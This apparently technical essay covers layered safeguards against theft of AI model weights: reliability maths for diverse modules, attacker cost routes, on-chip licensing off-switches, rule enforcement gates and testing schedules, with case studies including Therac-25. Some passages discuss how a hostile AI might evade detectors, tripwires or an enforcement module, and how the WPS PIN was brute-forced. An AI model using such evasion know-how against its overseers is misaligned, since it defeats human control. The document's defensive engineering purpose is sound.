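Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every team works in the same way and so struggles with the same situations. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed the teams' methods to differ. If method A produces difficulty θA and method B produces θB, then

P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the two methods tend to fail in the same situations and negative if one tends to work where the other fails. When it is negative, the two fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

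Suppose half of all accidental leaks from the server are slow and half are fast. One alarm reacts to high speed and the other to a large daily total. The speed alarm misses 1.9 per cent of slow leaks and 0.1 per cent of fast ones. The daily alarm does the reverse, so each misses 1 per cent overall. For either kind of leak, the chance that both alarms miss it is

0.019 × 0.001 = 0.000019,

about a fifth of the independent figure of 0.0001. Two speed alarms built by separate teams would both miss about 0.00018, nearly ten times as many leaks as the mixed pair.

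Designers have tried to force such differences by making teams use different programming languages or tools. Airbus did this for the flight-control software of the A320. Boeing decided against diverse software for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch mistakes in the requirements. When Littlewood and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2001, they knew of no catastrophic failure caused by a software design fault in a system with diverse versions, but they couldn't tell how much of that record was due to the diversity.

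A different programming language wouldn't have helped the students who forgot about the 180-degree angle. Modules that measure different things seem more promising. In nuclear plants, for example, one protection channel can read temperature while another reads pressure. The designer also has to keep the modules different over time. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging can make each version more reliable but also make the versions more alike.

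### A simple module that may be perfect

Even with diverse modules, the designer has to estimate a covariance. In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2011) found a type of pair that doesn't require this estimate. Their example was the Sizewell B nuclear plant in England, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. One contains about 100,000 lines of software, and the other is hard-wired and much simpler.

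Nobody would claim that the complex channel, A, is free of faults, so the useful figure is pA, the chance that it fails on a given demand. The simple channel, B, might have no design faults at all. For B, the useful figure is pB, the chance that it has at least one. The argument then has three steps:

1. The pair can fail only if A fails and B has a fault.
2. To be cautious, assume that a faulty B fails every time A does.
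3. A design fault in B is either there on every demand or on none. Knowing that it is there therefore says nothing about whether A will fail on this particular demand.

It follows that

P(pair fails) ≤ pA × pB.

This multiplication holds even if some situations are harder than others, because pB is the same in all of them. If A fails once in 1,000 demands and B has a 1 in 100 chance of having a fault, the pair fails at most once in 100,000 demands.

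In practice, people have to estimate both figures, and one misunderstanding of what the system is for can make both estimates wrong. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C that some shared mistake defeats both channels:

P(pair fails) ≤ C + pA × pB.

They suggest 1 in 100,000 for C, which doubles the total in the example to 2 in 100,000. British assessors commonly refuse to accept a figure below about 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 for any system, however good its parts look. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the approach to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

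This suits a small read-only module well. A circuit that compares an address with a short list has few enough possible states for engineers to prove that it never lets an unlisted address through. Nobody can change the circuit afterwards, so the proof stays valid, whereas updated firmware would need a new one. If a test ever reveals a failure, engineers can no longer claim the channel is perfect. Littlewood and Rushby would then replace the whole channel, which is the only way to correct mask ROM anyway.

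For the mistaken backup to an unlisted address, let A be the capped link with its detector, which fails 7 per cent of the time. Suppose the rules have a 1 per cent chance of containing a design fault, and set C at 1 in 10,000. The bound is

0.0001 + (0.07 × 0.01) = 0.0008.

This is close to the 0.0007 per backup in the second row of the first table, but unlike that figure, it does not depend on the two layers failing independently.

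The bound depends on several assumptions:

- Littlewood and Rushby leave out hardware breakdowns for simplicity. A circuit with a perfect design can still burn out, so the designer has to add that risk separately, with its own allowance for common causes.
- B has to guard against the same harm as A. The list of addresses does nothing against a backup sent to a listed one.
- "Perfect" means that B always prevents the harm, which isn't the same as meeting its written specification.
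- The rest of the system has to obey B.

The last two assumptions failed on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. Littlewood and Rushby recount that two engines lost power because their tanks were empty, although there was plenty of fuel in the others. Both computers that moved fuel between tanks had known faults, and the one in charge gave correct commands that never reached the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels and could produce a warning, but the warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed, probably to avoid false alarms. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. Proving the monitor's software correct would not have helped, because the requirements let two faulty computers block its warning.

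### How much credit a further module earns

A new module's *credit* is the number of times rarer it makes the harm, given the modules that are already there:

credit = 1 ÷ P(new module fails, given that all the others have failed).

A module that fails once in 100 demands earns a credit of 100 only if it is still that reliable when everything else has failed. In the example with hard situations, the second module earned 4. The designer can estimate credit as follows:

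1. Choose one starting event and one harm. If the module can't stop that harm in time, its credit is one. If it needs a detector or a member of staff, include their failures in its PFD.
2. Compare its row in the dependency table with the rows of the existing modules. Estimate what share of their failures has a cause that would also disable the new module.
3. List the situations in which the existing modules are most likely to fail, and test the new module in those. An average over ordinary days will be too flattering.
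4. Combine the two estimates. If s is the share from step 2 and q is the failure rate from step 3, the new module fails with probability s + (1 − s)q.
5. Stop claiming credit once the total reaches the limit for shared mistakes, such as 1 in 100,000.
6. Weigh the gain against the false trips the module will add. Littlewood and Rushby do this by multiplying the rate of each kind of failure by its cost.

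The estimate can improve once the loop is in use. *Conservative bounds for the pfd* describes how to start with a cautious figure for a two-channel system and revise it after a number of demands without a failure.

Take the worst row of the first table, in which a mistaken backup to a listed address gets the weights out once in 7 years. The designer is thinking of adding the second token bucket suggested earlier, which would stretch a full copy to about 20 days. It helps only if somebody notices in that time. If the bucket itself fails 1 per cent of the time and staff overlook the transfer 10 per cent of the time, this layer fails in

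1 − (0.99 × 0.9) ≈ 0.11

of cases. The bucket also uses firmware from the same supplier as the throttle, and the designer guesses that 5 per cent of the existing layer's failures would disable it too. The new layer then fails with probability

0.05 + (0.95 × 0.11) ≈ 0.15,

which is a credit of about 6.5. The weights would get out once in nearly 50 years.

However, the existing layer fails mostly because the detector misses the transfer. If staff learn about traffic only from the detector's screen, they will probably miss it too. Suppose they overlook 90 per cent of the transfers the detector misses. The credit then drops to about 1.1, and the second bucket is hardly worth installing. A daily message with the bucket's own count of the bytes sent would fix most of this and would cost much less than another throttle.

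## Judge the loop against an intelligent adversary

The credit calculation treats every leak as an accident, such as a backup sent to the wrong address. But a thief may wait for the hour when the detector works worst and come back the next day with a better plan, so a loop that is strong against accidents can still be weak against theft.

### The cheapest route

Take the two modules in the earlier example that each fail half the time in hard situations and rarely at other times. Hard situations make up 1 per cent of the total, so by accident both modules fail together about once in 400. An adversary who knows which situations are hard can create one on every attempt. Both modules then fail one time in four, and the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is

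1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.94.

The modules are the same as before, but the figure of 1 in 400 was an average over situations that arise by chance, and an adversary chooses the situation deliberately.

Design flaws make the difference even larger. A flaw that only one input in a billion triggers might never cause an accidental failure, but an adversary who finds that input can use it every time, on every server with the same module.

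A more useful measure of strength is the cost of the cheapest route. For each route out of the server, the designer adds up what an attacker would have to spend on its steps, and then takes the smallest total. With invented costs, the result might look like this:

| Route | Now | With a second throttle | With a locked rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the capped link | $5 million | $8 million | $5 million |
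| From a backup copy at another site | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Carrying out the disks | $0.2 million | $0.2 million | $1 million |
| Cheapest | $0.2 million | $0.2 million | $1 million |

The second throttle makes the capped link much harder to use, but it doesn't strengthen the loop, because a sensible thief wouldn't have used that link anyway. The lock on the rack makes the loop five times as hard to defeat. Nobody can measure exactly how hard each route is, but the designer often only needs to know which one is easiest.

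### How feedback turns a product into a sum

The costs along a route add up, whereas the probabilities of accidental failure multiplied. A combination lock shows why. A lock with four dials of 100 positions each has

100⁴ = 100 million combinations.

If every dial clicks when it reaches the right position, a thief can set the dials one at a time and needs at most

100 + 100 + 100 + 100 = 400 tries.

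In 2011, Viehböck, in *Brute forcing Wi-Fi Protected Setup*, found the equivalent of a click in home routers. Wi-Fi Protected Setup lets someone join a network by entering the router's eight-digit PIN. The last digit is a checksum calculated from the other seven, which leaves ten million possible PINs. But the router checks the PIN in two halves, and its refusal comes at a different point in the exchange depending on which half was wrong. A stranger can find the first half in at most 10,000 tries and then the second in at most 1,000, so the whole PIN takes at most

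10⁴ + 10³ = 11,000 tries.

At Viehböck's typical 1.3 seconds per try, that is just under four hours. If the router had checked the PIN as a whole, trying every possibility would have taken 150 days.

The mistake was in the Wi-Fi Protected Setup specification, so buying a different brand didn't help. CERT Coordination Center's *WiFi Protected Setup (WPS) PIN brute force vulnerability* (2011) lists nine affected manufacturers.

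Some routers temporarily blocked further attempts after several failures. The first column of results below comes from Viehböck, and the second uses the same arithmetic for a PIN checked as a whole.

| Longest time to find the PIN | Checked in halves | Checked as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| No lock-out | 4 hours | 150 days |
| One hour's lock-out after every five failures | 92 days | About 230 years |

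The lock-out makes the search about 550 times longer, and checking the PIN as a whole makes it about 900 times longer. The two gains multiply because neither measure helps the attacker get past the other. Viehböck thought even 92 days might not be enough, since routers typically run for months. In *Re-Breaking Wireless Protected Setup*, Maccari and Rosi also recommend delays between tries, but theirs grow with each failure.

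An attacker can also exploit a lock-out. One of Viehböck's test routers disabled PIN entry for hours after somewhere between 2 and 150 failures, so a stranger could have used it to keep the owner out. Like the holds discussed earlier, lock-outs in a governance loop are acceptable on commands that lift restrictions but not on commands that impose them.

There are two ways to stop an attacker from defeating the checks one at a time. The first is to hide which check failed. A module that makes several checks should complete all of them, take the same time whatever the result, and return a single refusal. It can record the reasons in a log that only staff can read. O'Gara and colleagues suggest something similar for tamper sensors, which could cross-check and trigger one another so that an attacker can't study them one by one. The drawback is that one false alarm may set off all of them.

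The second is to take away the attacker's progress. Suppose an attacker faces n barriers and gets past each with probability p per try. If every success is permanent, the attacker needs n ÷ p tries on average. If any failure sends the attacker back to the first barrier, the attacker needs 1 ÷ pⁿ runs on average. With four barriers and a 1 per cent chance at each, that is 400 tries in the first case and 100 million runs in the second.

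### What detection restores

Detection is the usual way to send an attacker back to the beginning. Suppose an attacker has to pass four layers, and each one catches the attempt with probability 0.3, independently. The chance of passing all four unseen is

(1 − 0.3)⁴ ≈ 0.24.

So four weak detectors, each with a 30 per cent chance of noticing an attempt, together catch about three attempts in four. They do far better against someone who needs many tries. If an attacker needs ten tries at each layer, and each try carries the same 30 per cent risk of detection, the chance of staying unseen falls to 0.7⁴⁰, or about 6 in 10 million. Searching for a Wi-Fi PIN takes 5,500 tries on average, so a router that raised the alarm on only one failed try in a thousand would still detect a search of that length more than 99 per cent of the time.

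The 24 per cent is the chance that a single attempt goes unseen. If the operators only block the attempts they catch, the attacker can keep trying, and after five attempts the chance that at least one has gone unseen is 75 per cent. After catching an attempt, the operators therefore have to repair the flaw, revoke the stolen key or replace the weights. The last layer may also catch an attempt too late to stop it, and without that layer 34 per cent of attempts get through.

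Independence matters as much here as it did for accidents. If one method of concealment works against all four detectors, 70 per cent of attempts go undetected. Babcock and colleagues wanted to put the detectors in the outer layers of a container, where an AI would find them harder to notice and avoid, and to prevent the AI from inspecting its tripwires in detail.

How well detection deters an attacker depends on what the attacker has to lose. O'Gara and colleagues use an earlier classification with three kinds of adversary. The first spends little and is very anxious to avoid discovery, the second spends a lot but still wants to stay hidden, and the third spends heavily and doesn't care who finds out. An alarm may be enough to stop the first kind, but it won't stop the third unless it triggers something that physically ends the attempt.

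### Ten thousand off-switches on one chip

A smuggler with a stolen chip can work on it in private for months, and no staff will respond to an alarm. A design for that situation has to rely on the number and quality of its barriers. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, by James Petrie, proposes thousands of them on each chip. These are the small security blocks described earlier, each with its own allowance of operations. A block renews its allowance as follows:

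1. It generates a random 128-bit challenge.
2. The chip's owner passes the challenge to the licensing authority.
3. If the authority approves, it signs the challenge with its private key. The result is a licence for that block.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has fixed in mask ROM, and raises the allowance.

Replaying an old licence would work only if a new challenge matched one the authority had already approved. Petrie puts the chance of that at about one in 10²⁵.

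The chip also holds no secret for a thief to extract, since a public key can check licences but not create them. Current location checks, however, rely on keys stored in the chip, which someone with physical access might extract, according to Tee and Happel in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. They propose recognising each GPU by its physical differences instead, and identified up to 100 per cent of GPUs correctly in small tests.

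Each block does a simple but essential part of the chip's work. For example, it might send data left or right depending on the first bit of an address. When the allowance runs out, the block stops doing its part and the chip's results are wrong. Removing the block doesn't help, because the chip needs the work the block does.

The blocks would be small. A compact circuit for checking signatures has about 9,000 gates, and Petrie allows 40,000 transistors for a whole block. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. He treats this as the share of chip area, which is reasonable for a rough estimate. He expects, however, that the blocks would complicate the chip's layout.

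The challenges also have to leave the data centre. Petrie puts their size at about 10 kB and notes that sending them out may worry operators of isolated data centres. His figure fits a chip with fewer than 1,000 blocks. With 10,000 blocks, the challenges come to 160 kB per chip for each licence. For a server with eight chips and daily licences, that is only 1.3 MB a day, but the data is random, so no detector can tell what it contains. The designer should count it against the cap on outgoing data.

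### What the redundancy buys

The main adversary Petrie considers is a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. It could spend up to $100,000 per chip, so the blocks have to make unlocking very expensive. He argues that the blocks reverse the defender's usual disadvantage. An attacker normally needs only one success, but here has to defeat block after block without damaging the chip.

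This works well against physical editing. Suppose a laboratory can disable a block in five minutes with a focused ion beam, a tool for altering finished circuits, and ruins the chip once in 1,000 edits. With one block, 99.9 per cent of chips survive. With 10,000 blocks, the work takes 35 days per chip, and the share that survive is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000045,

or about one chip in 22,000. The probabilities multiply because a ruined chip takes all the earlier progress with it.

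The number of blocks an attacker has to disable matters a lot. Petrie says in the introduction that it is every block, but later says it is the majority. If 5,000 edits were enough, one chip in 150 would survive. Tools also improve. Petrie notes that the smallest features on current AI chips are too fine for the most common ion beams, but O'Gara and colleagues warn that such equipment is becoming cheaper.

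| Attack | What 10,000 blocks add to one | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the circuits | Much | An enclosure; security circuits right beside the essential ones |
| Disturbing the voltage during a check | Much, if the blocks make their checks at different times | Sensors that reset the allowance |
| A design flaw shared by all blocks | Nothing, unless the blocks differ | Several independent designs; formal proof |
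| Running work on parts of the chip that no block controls | Nothing while such parts exist | An audit of the layout |
| A stolen signing key | Nothing | A quorum; different keys for different batches of chips |

Petrie suggests mixing several kinds of block on the same chip to guard against a shared flaw. One kind would replace the random number with a counter made of fuses, and 2,000 fuses would be enough for daily licences over five years. Others would use different cryptography or no cryptography.

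If an attacker has a 20 per cent chance of finding a usable flaw in each of four designs, and the chip needs all four to work, the chance of finding a flaw in every design is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent. The real figure would be higher, because separate teams tend to make some of the same mistakes, even when failures are accidental.

O'Gara and colleagues recommend varying the design between chips as well. Putting four designs on one chip makes that chip harder to unlock, whereas spreading them over four groups of chips means that one flaw unlocks only a quarter of the chips, though each chip is still as easy to unlock as before.

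No arrangement of blocks helps if someone steals the signing key, because every block will accept the thief's licences. *Resourced Authority* (2026), which sketches a licensing scheme for AI agents, treats whoever holds this key as the real governing authority. It relies on people and software outside the chip to judge whether an agent has done harm, since hardware can't determine this. Petrie leaves it to others to choose who should approve licences.

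### A delay and a short secret

The block without cryptography is the clearest example of two weak measures becoming strong together. Its designer can't assume that the mathematics behind signatures will stay unbroken, so the block uses a plain list of secrets instead.

Each block holds 10,000 secret bits in fuses, and the authority keeps a copy. A challenge names 50 positions, and the licence has to contain the bits at those positions. Every licence reveals 50 bits to anybody who records it. Petrie allows for about 100 licences in five years, which would reveal at most 5,000 bits, half of the secret. A forger would then know about 25 of the next 50 bits and have to guess the rest, which takes up to

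2²⁵ ≈ 34 million guesses.

At a million guesses a second, the search would take 34 seconds. If the block waits one second before it accepts another guess, the same search would take 388 days. The delay would also be weak by itself, because with only ten unknown bits a forger could try all 1,024 possibilities in 17 minutes.

The estimate of about a year assumes that exactly 25 bits are unknown, but the number varies because each challenge uses random positions. With half of the secret revealed, about one challenge in 770 leaves 14 or fewer bits unknown, and about one in 770 leaves 36 or more.

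| Unknown bits | Longest search at one guess per second |
|---|---|
| 14 | 4.6 hours |
| 25 | 388 days |
| 36 | About 2,200 years |

Each extra unknown bit doubles the time, so the average number of unknown bits is a poor guide to how long the easiest cases take. Petrie is cautious in another respect, because the positions in different challenges would overlap. As a result, 100 licences would typically reveal about 3,900 bits instead of 5,000, and a typical challenge would leave 30 bits unknown.

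The designer should still plan for the easy challenges, and could do so by doubling the length of both the secret and each licence. Even if half of the secret were revealed, only about one challenge in 1,000 would then leave 34 or fewer bits unknown, and searching 34 bits would take more than 500 years.

The authority's copy also needs protection, because anyone who stole it wouldn't have to guess. At 1,250 bytes per block, the list for a million chips with 1,000 such blocks each would take up 1.25 TB.

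### The case for one small gate

A different approach is to build as few parts as possible and prove that they work. Every extra module adds circuits, code and connections, any of which may contain a flaw. Elaborate rules have the same drawback. Gomes notes that early flexHEG devices may have to accept either weaker security or simpler rules.

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Governable AI*, take this approach for an AI that controls something dangerous, such as a car. The AI runs on one device and the car's controls are on another. Every command passes through a *rule enforcement module* between them, which compares it with signed rules and replaces a forbidden command with a safe one or with no action. If the rules are adequate, then for any command c and any state s of the car,

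module(c, rules, s) ∈ acceptable commands in state s.

The module has no memory of past commands and a limited range of inputs, so engineers could test it exhaustively or prove it correct. The adversary in this analysis has unlimited intelligence, the worst intentions, and full knowledge of the design and source code.

Wang and colleagues calculate that trying out 256-bit keys would take about 10⁴⁷ years even if everyone on Earth contributed a 128-core processor. No sensible adversary would attempt this, so they list nine other attacks. They answer most of these by arguing that one attack would require another. To bypass the module, the AI would have to take over the operating system, and to replace the module or the operating system, it would have to defeat the *trusted platform*, the hardware that checks their signatures at start-up. Most of the argument therefore depends on that platform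 being secure.

The argument also depends on two large assumptions. The first is that nobody attacks the hardware physically. That is a fair starting point for a model on a guarded server, because the model can't physically tamper with the hardware itself, but it would be a poor assumption for a smuggled chip, whose owner may have a laboratory. Petrie's blocks and this module are meant for different adversaries.

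The second assumption is that people can write adequate rules. The formal proof assumes that a suitable set of rules exists and shows that the module enforces the rules somebody has signed, but it can't show that the signed rules are suitable. Good rules seem possible for steering, and Wang and colleagues give the example of reducing any steering angle above a safe maximum to that maximum. For the example server, "send only to listed destinations" is just as easy to write. But nobody knows how to write a rule of this kind that recognises a harmful message to a listed destination, which is the gap shown in the harm table.

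Wang and colleagues make a third assumption that they don't list, which is that the operating system is free of flaws. A signature shows only that it is the one its developers approved. Their prototype runs on Linux, so the module depends on tens of millions of lines of code, and an adversary with unlimited intelligence would surely find a mistake somewhere in them. Sudhakar's circuit, which can only produce a few wired-in actions, comes closer to the ideal.

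The experiments are modest. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, planned routes on simple grid maps, and the module rejected steps that left the road and sent the model the reason.

| Map | Success without the module | With the module |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 90% | 100% |
| 5 × 5 | 70% | 100% |
| 7 × 7 | 10% | 100% |

These results show that the module catches mistakes and helps a cooperative model correct them. They don't show how well it would hold up against a hostile model, which might use the explanations to learn how to get past it. In other tests, standard Linux protections worked as intended, refusing to load an altered copy of the module and stopping another program from opening the port to the controls.

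Ansari finds a similar trade-off among devices that would meter a chip's computation. Thousands of separate blocks provide redundancy, but they are exposed on the chip's surface, with no single boundary protecting them all. One guarantee processor in an enclosure is easier to protect, but everything depends on it. He would start with chips' existing counters where operators cooperate, and use enclosed processors where the stakes are higher.

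The case for a small gate is convincing against adding parts that rely on one another, but much weaker against adding a second barrier that shares nothing with the first and can only veto. In the example loop, the list of destinations could be a small proven circuit, and the cap a separate device further along the cable. A flaw in the cap wouldn't allow unlisted destinations, and the cap would still limit the loss if the list were wrong.

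### Nvidia's objection to kill switches

Some modules give an attacker a new target. In August 2025, Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argued that built-in kill switches would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Nvidia's chips are in medical scanners and air-traffic systems, and a hardwired switch would be a flaw that their owners couldn't remove. Nvidia cites the Clipper chip of 1993, an encryption device with a built-in way for the US government to read messages. Researchers soon found fundamental flaws in it. Nvidia also argues that a single built-in control could bring down a whole system, contrary to the principle of defence in depth.

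Nvidia has a strong commercial interest in this argument. It sells the chips, and buyers abroad may avoid a product that a foreign government can switch off. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reports that Nvidia made the statement after a Chinese regulator summoned it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that US legislators were also proposing location checks for exported chips. Nvidia therefore had reasons to make the argument whether or not the engineering supports it.

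*The Chip Security Act*, by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, replies for the bill's supporters. It quotes a clause saying that the bill may not be interpreted as requiring a kill switch. The Fund says the location check, which relies on signal delay, could be a software update under the owner's control and would locate the chip only to within about 50 miles. The check would use the same channels that Nvidia's chips already use to prove their configuration, and it couldn't slow or stop the chip. The Fund also questions the industry's motives, citing an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024.

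This is a good defence of location checks, but it doesn't answer the objection to kill switches. The Fund says it doesn't want kill switches either.

Petrie's design partly addresses the objection, because his blocks have no "off" command for a hacker to send. A thief with the signing key could keep chips running but couldn't stop them. To stop them, a saboteur would have to cut off the supply of licences, by destroying every copy of the key or blocking the network, and then wait days for the allowances to run out. Petrie also requires that nobody be able to use the blocks to disable chips in legitimate use or extract data from them.

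The signing authority is a single point of failure because it could lose its keys, even though the thousands of blocks physically are not. Separate keys for separate batches of chips would limit the damage from one lost key. Owners would still have a control they can't remove, which is both Nvidia's complaint and the purpose of the design.

A milder restriction would further limit the harm a saboteur could do. Ma and Forzani consider a full-chip kill switch too drastic, because many threats don't require a complete halt and the switch would also stop other work on the same system. If a saboteur took control of a throttle instead, a hospital's scanner might slow down, but it would still work.

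Whether to accept the extra target depends on what the operators could do without it. An authority that wants to stop a smuggled chip in an unknown place has few alternatives to a built-in mechanism. The operators of the example server can unplug it at the rack, so a remote kill switch would add little and would give a saboteur another way to shut the server down.

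## Test the loop and keep it working

Anyone who plans to unplug the example server at the rack should try it first, because many servers have two power cables and keep running when somebody pulls one. The modules need testing too, because one that passed its factory tests may stop working when an engineer connects it to three others, or may break a year later without anybody noticing.

### The test sequence

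The tests need a dummy file in place of the weights. Random data will work, since it compresses about as badly as the weights do. The outside address should belong to a machine in the same room with no internet connection, so that a mistake like the one Meta blamed on its contractor can't turn the test into a breach.

1. Test each module alone, against its own specification. For the throttle, measure the most data that gets out after a quiet night and after nine quick restarts. For the signature check, send a replayed approval and an altered one.
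2. Remove each module in turn, leave the others running, and attempt every harm in the harm table.
3. Break the modules in pairs, then in every other combination if there are few enough.
4. Run the whole loop, from the detector to the restriction and back to normal service.

Removal tests are the most direct way to find out whether the loop is stronger than its best module. If the dummy file gets out only when the delay is missing, the delay is useful, but if removing the delay changes nothing, it adds no protection against that harm. Occasionally a theft will succeed with a module in place and fail without it. This would happen with a signature check that can release a file early, and including that check would weaken the loop. The engineers should also test the best module by itself so they can compare it fairly with the full loop.

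For the faults, give each module three states: working, stuck open and stuck closed. Four modules then have 3⁴ = 81 combinations.

| Broken modules | Combinations |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| One | 8 |
| Two | 24 |
| Three | 32 |
| Four | 16 |

Five of the seven harms in the harm table are guarded against by at least one module, so testing every combination against each of those five takes 405 runs. Transferring a 10 GB dummy file takes 1,000 seconds at the capped rate. If every run takes that long, the full set takes just under five days, mostly unattended. Ten modules would have 59,049 combinations, which is too many to test, but only 201 of those have two faults or fewer, so testing up to two faults at a time is still practical.

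Someone should write down the expected result before each run, because a surprising result is easy to explain afterwards. A wrong prediction usually means the dependency table is missing an entry.

The 81 combinations leave out a throttle that sticks at its last setting. Adding that as a fourth state for every module makes 256 combinations. The order of the faults can matter too. Short runs miss slow problems, such as the log buffer that takes 11 hours to fill, so a few runs should last a whole weekend.

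In the last stage, the engineers start copying the dummy file without telling the staff on duty. They record when the alarm goes off, when the link closes and how much data has left by then. The key-holders then reopen the link, and the engineers check that it comes back at 10 MB/s rather than 100 Gbit/s.

American nuclear plants do something similar with mock attacks. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Security*, each plant used to have one about every eight years, and referees caused delays because they had to judge who had shouted "Bang!" first. A drill that stops for rulings can't measure a response time. The players now use laser guns, and after the attacks of September 2001 the regulator increased the frequency to about once every three years. That would still be too long a gap for the example loop, whose staff and firmware may change several times in three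 years.

OpenAI has disclosed some of its own response times. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims for its monitoring system to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computation it covers. Model outputs end within 35 seconds of a stop command, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

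At the example loop's cap of 10 MB/s, about 36 GB could leak in an hour and 35 seconds, less than the 62.5 GB of a compressed copy of the weights. Without the cap, 438 GB could leak in the 35 seconds alone. Both times are OpenAI's own figures for software controls, and the hour starts only once something has aroused suspicion.

### Faults that other layers hide

Engineers remove modules during testing because a working layer can hide a broken one for years. Nobody looks for the fault as long as the working layer prevents harm.

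The best-known case is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, causing deaths and serious injuries. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened. The machine could treat patients with a weak electron beam, or with X-rays, which it made by firing a far stronger beam at a metal target. At a hospital in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed the code for X-rays by mistake and corrected it to electrons within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. The software did not register part of the correction, so the strong beam came on with no target in its way.

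The older Therac-20 contained the same software error, but *The Therac-25 Incidents* explains that the machine's hardware interlocks limited the consequences. A Therac-20 at a radiotherapy school in Chicago blew fuses up to three times a week whenever new students were learning to use it, because they made unusual corrections at the keyboard. Then the trouble would stop for months. Nobody connected the blown fuses with a software error until a physicist at the school heard about the Tyler accidents and looked for one.

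The Therac-25 had an interlock system that cut the power when hardware malfunctioned. According to *Therac-25 software development and design*, the computer monitored this system. But at Tyler the hardware carried out a wrong command without malfunctioning. The manufacturer's safety analysis had apparently left out software errors, so the earlier machines' record looked like evidence that the software was safe, even though much of that record was due to their interlocks.

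There was never an official investigation, and Leveson warns in *Medical Devices* that information about how the manufacturer developed the software is incomplete. The evidence for the fault itself is better, because the hospital's physicist and the operator reproduced it.

For the example loop, this means that when one layer catches a problem, the operator records it as a failure of the layer before it. If the fixed rules block a message to an unlisted address, no harm has been done, but somebody should find out why the server tried to send it. The Chicago fuses were this kind of warning. An operator should also be slow to remove a module on the grounds that it has "never had to act", since it may have been acting every week.

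In *The Therac-25*, written about 30 years after the accidents, Leveson notes that software often controls the hardware backups that remain, so the tester should check whether a "hardware" throttle will still hold if its firmware is wrong. Leveson and Turner also point out that most computer-related accidents come from mistakes in the requirements rather than the code. Tests that follow only the specification will pass a module that correctly implements a wrong requirement, which is a good reason to work from the harm table as well.

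### How often to test

Suppose a module breaks without any symptom, as one that sticks open usually does. It stays broken until the next test. Since the fault is equally likely at any point between tests, it lasts on average for half the interval. If λ is the rate of such undetected faults and T is the time between tests, the average probability of failure on demand is roughly

λ × T ÷ 2.

At one fault per million hours, yearly tests (8,760 hours apart) give about 0.0044 and monthly tests (730 hours apart) give about 0.00037. The formula assumes that the module doesn't wear out, that each test finds every fault, and that repairs are immediate.

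It also leaves out the effect of the test itself. If an engineer has to switch the module off for an hour each time, the weights are less protected for that hour, so frequent tests can do more harm than good.

| Time between tests | From undetected faults | From the tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.0044 | 0.0001 | 0.0045 |
| One month | 0.0004 | 0.0014 | 0.0017 |
| One week | 0.0001 | 0.0060 | 0.0060 |

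A thief who knows the timetable can arrive during the test, and then the average is irrelevant. It is better to close the link while the module is off, so that the tests interrupt service for an hour but don't reduce protection.

Incomplete tests are a harder problem. Suppose the monthly test always misses a tenth of the faults. Over a ten-year life, those faults alone contribute an average of 0.0044, as much as all the faults would if everything were tested properly but only once a year. Testing for the other nine-tenths more often would then hardly help, and the money would be better spent on a more thorough test.

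A small disadvantage of testing all the modules on the same morning is that their chances of being broken all peak at the same time, just before the test. For two modules with failure rate λ and test interval T, the average chance that both are broken is λ²T²/3 if the tests coincide and 5λ²T²/24 if they are half an interval apart, so coinciding tests make it 1.6 times as likely.

The maintenance visit matters much more. Suppose that on one visit in 1,000, a technician misunderstands the instructions and leaves whatever they worked on in its test setting. If one technician services all four modules on the same visit, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the whole loop is off. If four technicians each serviced one module and made independent mistakes, the chance would be one in a trillion. The real chance would be higher because technicians read the same manual, but spreading the work over different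 days and people still removes an obvious shared cause of failure. Technicians should also confirm that each module is back in service before starting on the next.

### Buncefield

On the night of 10 December 2005, Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, was filling with petrol. *Buncefield*, the official report by the Competent Authority Strategic Management Group, says the tank had a gauge that staff used to monitor the filling and an independent high-level switch meant to stop it automatically if the level rose too far. The gauge stuck and the switch didn't work. Petrol overflowed, and the vapour exploded the next morning.

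Both faults were preventable. The gauge had stuck intermittently since a service in August, according to the website Human Factors 101, and neither the site's managers nor the maintenance contractors dealt with it effectively. Elliott (2016) counts 14 gauging faults in three months in *CAST Analysis of the Buncefield Incident*. The switch needed a padlock to hold it in its working position, but nobody fitted one. The supplier hadn't made clear to the installer, the maintenance contractor or the site operator how important the padlock was.

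The European Commission's Joint Research Centre describes a third safeguard of sorts, a function in the gauging system that could compare the intended movement of fuel with the actual movement and raise an alarm if they differed. Apparently nobody had set it up correctly for Tank 912 that night. The example loop's comparison of byte counts would be just as useless if nobody configured it.

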